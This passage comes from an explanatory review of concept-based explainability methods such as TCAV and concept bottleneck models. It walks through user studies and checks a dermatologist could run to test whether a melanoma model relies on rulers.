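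None of these guarantees the others. A radiologist who learns that the model grades every tagged X-ray as severe can predict its answers well and will trust it less. Another may trust the model because its explanation mentions bone spurs, then accept a wrong grade she would have caught on her own. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations often made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, even incorrect ones, without making their final decisions more accurate.

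### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who compared explanations from two picture collections, also tested how well people can work with concepts. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

The explanations were weighted lists of concepts. One for "bedroom" added 4.2 points if the picture showed a bed and subtracted 1.3 if it showed a sofa. Participants looked at a picture and ticked the listed concepts they could see. The software used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible scenes. Participants then guessed which scene the model had chosen. Different groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

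| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing among four scenes would be right 25 per cent of the time, so both kinds of explanation may have helped, although no group went without one. Concepts had little or no advantage over examples. With 25 people in each of the two groups and standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points, the standard error of the difference between 64.8 and 60.0 is

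√(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) ≈ 7.7 points

The observed difference of 4.8 points could easily be due to chance.

The study's conditions also favoured the concept explanations. In the concept groups, the researchers took each participant's answer to be the scene that scored highest from their ticks, not the scene the participant guessed. They also used only pictures for which the correct ticks would produce the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. In ordinary use, the explanation would sometimes point to a different scene from the one the model chose.

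Participants then saw how often explanations of each length matched the model's answer, and chose the length they preferred. Of these participants, 28 per cent preferred 8 concepts, 33 per cent preferred 16, 21 per cent preferred 32 and only 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

That limit is based mainly on preference, because nobody had to work with a longer list. Recognition fell by about 15 points between 8 and 32 concepts, and predictions were no better with 32. Eight may therefore be a more sensible number when people have to check every concept themselves. Many methods use far more than 32 concepts, and some use more than a thousand. A program can still use a long list internally and show people only the few concepts that matter most for each case.

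### Predicting a model from its concept scores

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that tested prediction with scores closer to those of TCAV. In it, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at 40 pictures and predicted whether an image classifier would label each one "zebra". Many were difficult, such as a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

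People who received only basic information about the classifier were right 69 per cent of the time. A second group also saw how much concepts such as stripes and a horse-like shape mattered for the zebra class as a whole, and was right 65 per cent of the time. A third group saw these class-wide scores and separate scores for each picture, and was right 82 per cent of the time.

The class-wide scores did not help and may have done slight harm. Someone who knows that stripes generally matter to a model can't tell from that alone whether it will respond to the faint stripes on one animal. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledged that class-wide scores may not have suited their task, which was about individual pictures.

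The improvement with the picture-by-picture scores needs some caution, because those scores can reveal the model's answer. In the simplest case, at the last layer of a model with two classes, the formula Schrouff and colleagues derived amounts to

concept score = k × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the class, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the concept's direction matches the direction the model uses to decide. If k is 0.5, a picture with p = 0.9 scores 0.2 and one with p = 0.1 scores −0.2. A participant could predict the model's answer from the sign of the score without thinking about stripes.

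The zebra classifier had 1,000 classes, so this formula does not describe it exactly. But the scores for the zebra-donkey cross, which the model did not label a zebra, were close to zero for every concept, and participants could have taken that as a hint. The scores also helped less on pictures the model got wrong, where a warning would be most useful. With both kinds of score, participants' accuracy rose from 66 to 84 per cent on pictures the model labelled correctly, but only from 68 to 74 per cent on the 11 it got wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. All the participants worked in machine learning, so non-experts might have done worse.

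### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

People who use a model for advice need to make good decisions more than they need to predict its answers. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether concept explanations help them do so. Its two studies, with 705 participants in total, used bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and compute their answers from those concepts.

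In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails, and "striped chest" and "white throat" for birds.

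Participants had one of four levels of support. The table gives the percentage of items they classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of AI support improved accuracy, but adding concepts made no significant difference overall. Concepts seemed to help people notice the model's mistakes, though. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only its answer.

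With sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, while the group that saw only the model's answer did not. However, the gaps of three and four points between the concept groups and the answer-only group were not significant, so these results don't show that seeing concepts helped more than seeing only the answer.

People who changed the model's concepts were more accurate than those who saw only its answers. Of the 86 people who could change the sparrow model's concepts, 30 never did. The other 56 were 86 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for the answer-only group, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants also used the feature as its designers intended, changing 33 per cent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5 per cent of those it had got right.

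Anyone who accepted every answer from the model would have been right 80 per cent of the time. The full group with changeable concepts did only three points better. When the model was wrong, they got 60 per cent of the birds right, while the averages imply that people working alone got roughly 69 per cent of those same birds right. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that the model's mistakes may have misled some people even when they could inspect its concepts.

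### When concepts seem to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept explanations are more likely to help when people find the task hard, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people actively use them.

The researchers use "hard" to mean that people feel unsure, since unaided accuracy was similar in the two studies. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25 per cent of their answers about emails but only 12 per cent of those about sparrows. The bird concepts, such as a striped chest, were also clearer than the email concepts, such as an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the labels for birds and 74 per cent for emails.

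The sparrow task was less familiar, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text, so the studies can't show how much each of these differences mattered. Separating the effects of familiarity and clarity would require an unfamiliar task with vague concepts and a familiar task with clear ones.

The evidence for active use has a different weakness. Participants chose whether to change any concepts, and those who did may have been more motivated from the start. Bogani and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it explains the whole result, because excluding inactive participants did not improve accuracy as much in the email study. Their argument is reasonable, but extra effort may help more when the task is to examine the markings on a bird.

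Concepts may also have helped by teaching people about the task rather than about the model. Most people would not know which markings separate two species of sparrow, but they can learn where to look from a label such as "striped chest". In the email study, the instructions for the concept groups stated which concepts pointed to fraud. A printed list of useful features, with no AI model, might have produced some of the same benefit. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Das, Chernova and Kim that fits this explanation, although it had only 15 people in each condition. After a session with concept explanations, participants improved at two game-like tasks that they then did without help.

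Seeing the concepts did not make people trust the model more, as overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups with AI support in either study. In both studies, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the model could outperform a human novice. They had presumably seen some of its mistakes, so their lower opinion may have been justified.

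Mistakes in the concepts can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In the sparrow study, people who could see the concepts but not change them tended to follow the model's correct answers less often as the number of wrong concepts rose. People who could correct the concepts did not show this pattern, and the difference between the groups was significant. The analysis was exploratory, and no bird had more than two wrong concepts.

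### Blackjack players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models with lay people and with experts. In the lay study, 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. The model's concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card.

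One version of the model chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time. The researchers made a weaker version, which chose it 81.3 per cent of the time, by training it on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design. For each version, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had saliency maps as well. Each of the eight groups had 13 people.

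Showing people the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the accurate model and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the weaker one. The overall improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test. Letting people change the concepts brought no further significant gain, and only 23 of the 52 people who could do so did. When people changed a concept, they agreed with the model more often (87 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent). Furby and colleagues warn that this added trust was sometimes misplaced.

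In the expert study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures of skin conditions with help from a model that was right about 70 per cent of them. The seven participants who changed at least one concept had an accuracy of 78.6 per cent, almost the same as the 78.0 per cent of those who changed none.

On pictures where doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent on the others. Furby and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign of better-judged trust because it is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. But doctors can agree with a model about as often as it is right and still agree with it on the wrong cases. If a model is right about seven of ten lesions and a doctor agrees with it on seven, including all three of its mistakes, the doctor has rejected three correct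 answers and diagnosed only four lesions correctly. The doctors may also have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model.

The results also complicate the case for letting people correct a model. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, corrections made the model's answers more accurate. When real people made the corrections, the concept values usually became more accurate, but the answers generally did not improve, except with the weaker Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think the models weighted the concepts differently from how people would. A doctor can therefore accurately correct the model's description of a lesion and still make its diagnosis worse.

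Participants also rated the quality of the explanations on a standard questionnaire. Blackjack players who had the accurate model but no explanation gave an average rating of 0.74 out of 1, as high as the average in some groups that had concepts. A favourable rating on such a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that concepts made a difference.

Bogani and colleagues criticise the small groups and note that Blackjack is not a typical use for these models. They also point out that sliders are a confusing way to change concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth ten. Each player had only one game without the model, and it always came first, so that game is a poor measure of how people would do unaided. The expert study had no group without support and none that saw only the model's answer, so it can't show whether the concepts, or even the model,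 helped the doctors.

### More trust, but little more accuracy

A larger medical study distinguishes trust from accuracy more clearly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for established signs of melanoma, such as white lines or black dots at a lesion's edge. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs, then names them and marks where they are.

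In one study, 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first without AI, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation too. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and moles, rose from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent when they saw the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. But with the explanation, clinicians' trust in the system rose by 17.5 per cent and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3 per cent.

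Well-placed trust would lead clinicians to accept more correct diagnoses without accepting more wrong ones. With explanations, their agreement with the system rose from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent overall, and from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent when the system was wrong. The increase for wrong diagnoses was not significant, so the study does not establish that explanations led clinicians to accept more mistakes, but there is no sign that they became better at rejecting them. Clinicians also trusted the system slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own, so an explanation could strengthen a belief they already held.

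The clinicians with the most experience examining magnified images of skin gained the most from the explanations. Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation. People may therefore need domain knowledge to use concepts, even those a profession has agreed on. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice with the system may account for some of the changes in confidence and trust.

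Accuracy results were somewhat better in a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eye movements. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations based on medical signs than with a standard AI system, and the difference was statistically significant. This gain was less than half of the six points that the earlier group of clinicians had gained from the AI's diagnosis alone.

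Research on other kinds of medical explanation also finds that explanations increase trust more often than they improve safety. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong predictions, and two found mixed results or no effect. Most of the 51 studies involved ten or fewer clinicians, and only six used concept-based explanations, so the review provides limited evidence about concepts.

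### Would people's own concepts serve them better?

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose which concepts participants would see, sometimes drawing on a profession's established signs. The results therefore show how well people can use concepts supplied by someone else, but not whether they would do better with their own.

People may benefit from defining the concepts themselves. They know what they meant by a concept, which should make it easier to identify, and they may be more willing to examine the results. But a novice who has never compared two species of sparrow would probably not think to ask about a striped chest, so letting that person choose the concepts could remove the most useful part of the explanation. Someone with expertise in the subject, such as a dermatologist, is in a better position to choose.

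How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. Schrouff and colleagues found that class-wide scores did not help people predict individual answers. TCAV's class-wide scores also don't let users change a concept in one picture and see a new answer, and the clearest benefit in the sparrow study was among people who changed concepts. A user-defined concept with a TCAV score may therefore be of little help to a doctor diagnosing one patient. It is better suited to deciding whether to use a model at all, the decision participants faced in the experiment with the flawed dog-breed classifiers.

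Researchers could test whether people benefit from defining their own concepts by having one person define a set and giving the same set to a second person with similar knowledge. Both would use the same explanations to make the same decisions. If the first person did better, the advantage would come from having defined the concepts, since both would have the same set. Comparing both with a third person who used a standard list from the profession would show whether concepts chosen by experts would have helped either of them more.

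## Which checks would justify trust, and who can carry them out?

Suppose a dermatologist suspects that a melanoma model relies on rulers. Doctors lay a ruler beside a lesion to measure it, and if they mostly do this with lesions that worry them, a model could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. She collects 60 photographs with a ruler and 60 without, and TCAV gives "ruler" a score of 0.9 for melanoma. Before she reports a fault, she could check whether the vector represents rulers, whether the model's answers depend on rulers, and how much of the model's behaviour her concepts account for. The first is easier to check than the other two.

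### Accuracy on new photographs

She keeps 20 photographs of each kind out of training, and the linear classifier classifies 36 of those 40 correctly. To rule out luck, Schrouff and colleagues draw 100 resampled versions of the example set. They train one vector with the true labels and ten with shuffled labels for each version, and accept the concept only if fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled vectors do as well as the real ones. Software can run both checks without the user's help.

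A poor result is more useful than a good one. If the classifier is right only 55 per cent of the time, she can stop, because a TCAV score from that vector would mean very little. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, the vector might encode something other than the ruler, such as the lighting at the one clinic that always uses rulers.

### Looking at sorted photographs

The software can also rank a few hundred new photographs by how far each lies along the ruler vector, and the dermatologist can judge the result without help. If the first 50 show rulers beside all kinds of lesions, the vector probably represents rulers. If they show large lesions or pen marks, the vector also represents something other than rulers.

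People read such rankings consistently when the pictures are simple. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 20 people saw the ten pictures closest to each of five vectors and chose the shape the pictures had in common from a list of 15. With each of the five methods tested for finding the vectors, people agreed on at least 4.4 of the five shapes on average. But people could agree even when a method had missed relevant shapes. With ACE, they agreed on 4.6 shapes, although only three of the five shapes that determined the correct answers were found.

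Ranking photographs can't show which of two features a vector encodes if the features always occur together. For example, if every ruler in the archive lies beside a large lesion, the top photographs will show both, whether the vector encodes rulers or large lesions.

Users can also check whether a concept named in an explanation is in the picture. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, measured how often it is. Using a network trained on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, they trained a vector for each of the 112 attributes from roughly 100 example pictures. They then trained one extra layer to predict the species from the attribute values alone. They calculated an attribute's importance for a photograph by multiplying its value by its weight for that species.

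In photographs that the model classified correctly, the most important attribute was present only 55 per cent of the time. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top attribute was "white throat". The vectors alone were more accurate: across the whole test set, the attribute with the highest value was present 84 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the attribute with the highest importance. Much of the error therefore came from the weights.

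Part of this gap may be harmless. The lack of a white throat can be good evidence for a species, and the measure counts "white throat" as a mistake even when it is listed for that reason. But someone who sees "white throat" at the top of the list will assume that the bird has one.

Aysel and colleagues also checked where in the picture the vectors responded. For the most important attribute, the most responsive twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the right body part 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a region placed at random. They describe their measures as sanity checks that don't show whether an explanation is useful. The dermatologist could run the same check with a heat map of the ruler vector, which should highlight the ruler, not the lesion.

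### Decoy concepts

A decoy is a concept that should not matter to the model. The dermatologist might choose the colour of the cloth under the patient's arm, collect examples in the same way and compute a score. If the cloth's colour also scores 0.9, she can conclude little from the ruler's score.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, a task that doesn't require colour. When red and green were equally common in both classes, TCAV gave colour no importance. They then made 90 per cent of the horizontal bars red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. The network still ignored colour, giving the same answer when they recoloured a bar, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

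Schrouff and colleagues found that even the balanced version could give a false result. Their network made no mistakes on the test images and did not use colour, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test at two of the three layers. Their own variant, which measures how the class score changes along a path from a neutral image instead of over one tiny step, did not produce this error.

The biased bars show why the cloth may be too easy a test. If the cloth appears equally often with melanomas and harmless moles, it lacks the association that makes the ruler's score suspect. A decoy that appears more often with melanoma would be a fairer comparison, but the model might actually use it, and she has no way to know. A specialist with the training data could instead train a control model on photographs in which rulers are equally common in both classes. If "ruler" scored 0.9 there too, the original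 score would not be evidence that the first model relies on rulers.

### Repeating the test

A colleague could independently collect a second set of ruler photographs, and software can repeat the test with other negative sets and at other layers, since results sometimes differ between layers. The most useful repetition is for the dermatologist to rebuild the vector from harmless moles only, some with rulers and some without. The diagnosis then can't separate the two sets, which addresses the worry that the vector encodes suspicious lesions.

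Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* on a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second stretches of heart recordings. They tested three concepts, such as irregular timing between beats, at three layers. When they rebuilt the vectors from stretches without atrial fibrillation, six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one stopped being significant and one became significant.

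Jennah and colleagues then trained the network four more times, changing only its random starting weights and the order of the training data. For four of the nine results, at least one new network gave a significant result in the opposite direction to the original. They count three results that held in all five networks, but one of those was not significant in the original, so only two meet their own rule.

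One small network and one collection of recordings are too little evidence to tell how common such reversals are. A reversal doesn't prove the original score wrong, since two separately trained networks may really use a concept differently. Reversals matter most if the hospital plans to install an updated model, because the old model's result may not apply to the new one. The dermatologist can't retrain a finished model, and a specialist would need the original training data to do it.

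### Adding and removing the ruler

None of the checks so far changes a photograph and watches what the model does. Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring exactly that. With p(x) for the probability of melanoma that the model gives to photograph x, the causal concept effect of rulers is

CaCE = E[ p(x) | do(ruler = 1) ] − E[ p(x) | do(ruler = 0) ]

E is an average over photographs. The "do" comes from the study of cause and effect, and means that somebody adds or removes the ruler and changes nothing else. Without it, the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain rulers with photographs that don't, and those may differ in many other ways.

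| Lesion | Probability without ruler | Probability with ruler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

In this invented example, the average change is 0.15. Suppose photographs with rulers in the hospital's archive have an average probability of 0.70, and those without have 0.30. The ruler itself would then account for 0.15 of the 0.40 difference, and the other 0.25 would come from doctors measuring the more suspicious lesions.

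Goyal and colleagues compared the true effect with TCAV scores for the coloured bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in.

| Concept and how often it appears in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Estimate from altered test pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
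| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score is a share of pictures and the causal effect is a change in probability, so their scales differ. Still, readers would take a score of 0.76 as a sign that colour mattered, even though colour had no effect.

The middle columns come from an image generator that Goyal and colleagues trained for cases where nobody can edit the pictures directly. Generating both pictures of a pair from scratch worked well, but generating only the counterpart of a real test picture roughly halved the larger effects. Goyal and colleagues also warn that a generator can learn the association it should remove, for example by adding a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.

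Rulers are easy to test without a generator. The dermatologist can photograph 40 lesions with and without a ruler, then compare the model's outputs for each pair. She doesn't need to compute a vector, choose a layer or have any training in machine learning. Unlike TCAV, this test also works when she can't access the model's activations. She could take a third photograph of each lesion with a strip of plain card to check whether the model responds to rulers or to any object beside the lesion.

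Painting a grey box over the ruler in old photographs would be a poorer substitute. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to tests that delete concepts, because a deletion may leave part of the concept behind, disturb other concepts, or produce a picture unlike any the model was trained on. The model's response to such a picture may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary ones.

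An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If the ruler raised the probability by 0.2 for half the lesions and lowered it by 0.2 for the rest, the average causal effect would be zero. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore measured the change for each text separately in *CEBaB*. Paid crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect, such as the food or the noise, changed and everything else stayed the same. For 99 per cent of the edits, most of the five checkers agreed that the aspect had the intended value. People without special training can evidently carry out this kind of test on text.

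Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods predicted the change in a model's rating. A simple baseline did best overall. It compared the model's rating of the original review with its rating of another review that already had the desired combination of aspects. TCAV did worse, as did ConceptSHAP, a method that Yeh and colleagues built on their completeness score. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect and TCAV did not.

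*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with longer texts: medical forum posts, job applications and interviews with nurses. GPT-4o wrote the texts from a list of concept values, and a set of equations determined how the concepts influenced one another. Changing an applicant's gender, for example, could also change their education and work experience. GPT-4o then rewrote the text but kept the other personal details the same.

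Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best method again matched each text with a similar existing one, and had an average error of 0.34, where 0 is perfect. Asking a language model to write the altered text gave an error of 0.55, although earlier work on the restaurant reviews had found that approach better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which is enough to score well on the restaurant benchmark, but that such edits do not necessarily reflect how concepts influence one another. A combination of ConceptSHAP and TCAV identified only one of the three most influential concepts in each of the two published examples that included it.

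Both the texts and the equations behind them are artificial, but the reversal still matters to anyone who hopes software will do the editing. Before a language model can write the altered text, somebody has to decide what should stay the same. That depends on whether the question is "what if this applicant's name were a woman's?" or "what if this applicant had grown up as a woman?"

### Completeness

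Even if the photographs confirm that rulers raise the model's predicted probability of melanoma, the model may also rely on something nobody has tested. Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps when it receives only the chosen concepts.

The software computes how strongly each part of a photograph matches each concept vector and sets weak matches to zero. Write c(x) for the resulting list of numbers. A small network, g, learns to turn c(x) back into activations for the chosen layer, and the rest of the model, h, computes its answer from them as usual. With f(x) for the original activations and a for the accuracy of guessing,

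completeness = [ best accuracy of h(g(c(x))) over all g − a ] / [ accuracy of h(f(x)) − a ]

If the melanoma model is normally right 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent when it receives just rulers and five clinical signs, and guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, the completeness score for those concepts is (0.71 − 0.50) / (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.6. In their later chapter, Yeh and colleagues suggest that users of TCAV compute this score for their own concepts and label more concepts if the score is too low. The dermatologist would learn from the score that something was missing, but not what it was.

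ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. Suppose completeness is 0.3 with rulers alone, 0.4 with the clinical signs alone and 0.6 with both. Rulers add 0.3 if they are included first and 0.2 if they are included after the clinical signs. Their share is the average, 0.25, and the clinical signs get the remaining 0.35.

Completeness can fall sharply when one concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of independent concepts is present, with each concept present half the time. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the answer, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

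A high score is harder to interpret. The 2024 paper *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* proved that in the simplest case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, the part of the score that depends on the concept is determined by the model's average prediction with the concept and its average prediction without it. If a model predicts melanoma for 80 per cent of photographs with rulers and 30 per cent of an equal number without, knowing whether there is a ruler lets one guess the model's prediction correctly 75 per cent of the time. That figure would be the same if the model ignored rulers and responded only to the lesions that doctors chose to measure.

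Kumar and Ahuja found a more basic problem when they ran the completeness test on explanations of known quality. They used the last layer of an image classifier, where the layer's own weights provide a perfect explanation, and compared that explanation with one made of random directions and importances. In one version of the test, the answer reconstructed from the perfect explanation matched the model's for 9 per cent of pictures, while the answer reconstructed from the random one matched for 98 per cent. They blame the small network g, which has about a million adjustable numbers and does work that no human reader could do.

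Their own measure, SURF, replaces g with a sum. It multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance, adds up the results for each class, and compares these totals with the model's outputs for all classes. On one version of the measure, 0 means the class probabilities match exactly and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven discovery methods with five concepts per class. The best, a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.195, while CRAFT scored 0.878 and ConceptSHAP 0.882. They concluded that none of the seven was faithful.

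That is a strict standard. CRAFT was never likely to reproduce the scores of all the other classes, because it finds the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. Its Sobol indices also measure how much a concept influences a score, but not whether the concept raises or lowers it. SURF applies only to discovered concepts at a model's last layer. It can't evaluate a TCAV score for a concept such as rulers, because TCAV doesn't include a way to combine concepts into a prediction.

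Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, offer a guarantee in place of a test. If software can rebuild a layer's activations from the concepts with a typical error of r, and the model's output never changes more than L times as fast as those activations, then

error in the model's output ≤ L × r

With r = 0.1 and L = 2, the concepts lose at most 0.2 of the output. TCAV does not rebuild the activations, so the guarantee would cover a user's own concepts only if someone added a step that does. Even then, the guarantee would not show that the vector named "ruler" represents rulers.

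### Who does the work

| Check | Dermatologist | Software | Machine-learning specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new photographs | Supplies them | Does the rest | Not needed |
| Sorted photographs | Looks and judges | Ranks them | Not needed |
| Decoys | Suggests them | Computes their scores | Trains a control model |
| Repetition | Builds new example sets | Varies layers and negative sets | Retrains the model |
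| Adding or removing a ruler | Photographs each lesion twice | Not needed | Not needed for rulers |
| Completeness | Suggests more concepts | Computes the score | Judges what it means |

The dermatologist can do much of the checking herself, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep TCAV accessible. The pathologists who worked out why their image searches were failing had no training in machine learning. A program could withhold the TCAV score until the dermatologist had looked at the sorted photographs and tested two decoys. Specialists learn from experience not to trust a vector just because it has 90 per cent accuracy, and required checks like these could protect people who lack that experience.

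The opposing view is that even if a program runs every check, the user still has the hardest part, interpreting the results. Suppose the ruler vector is accurate and the sorted photographs look right, but one decoy scores 0.7 and two layers disagree. The user has to decide whether the decoy was fair and which layer to rely on, and no default setting can make those decisions. Even the researchers who studied the melanoma concepts could not determine what had gone wrong. None of the studies of these checks tested whether non-experts with good software would reach the right conclusion.

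How much expertise she needs also depends on what she wants to claim. If 40 pairs of photographs show that a ruler raises the model's predicted probability of melanoma, she has good grounds to report a fault, and she didn't need a specialist to find it. Telling the hospital that the model is sound is a much broader claim, because it covers concepts she never thought of, and completeness scores are not yet reliable enough to support it.

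The claim that non-experts can use TCAV is weakest for concepts they can't physically remove, which is where TCAV would be most useful. The best check on the ruler result doesn't use TCAV. A user can move the ruler away, photograph the lesion again, and see whether the model's prediction changes. She can't do this with irregular streaks, because they are part of the lesion. She would have to rely on the concept vector, or on an image generator that someone has trained and tested, and she would need a specialist to tell her whether either had worked.
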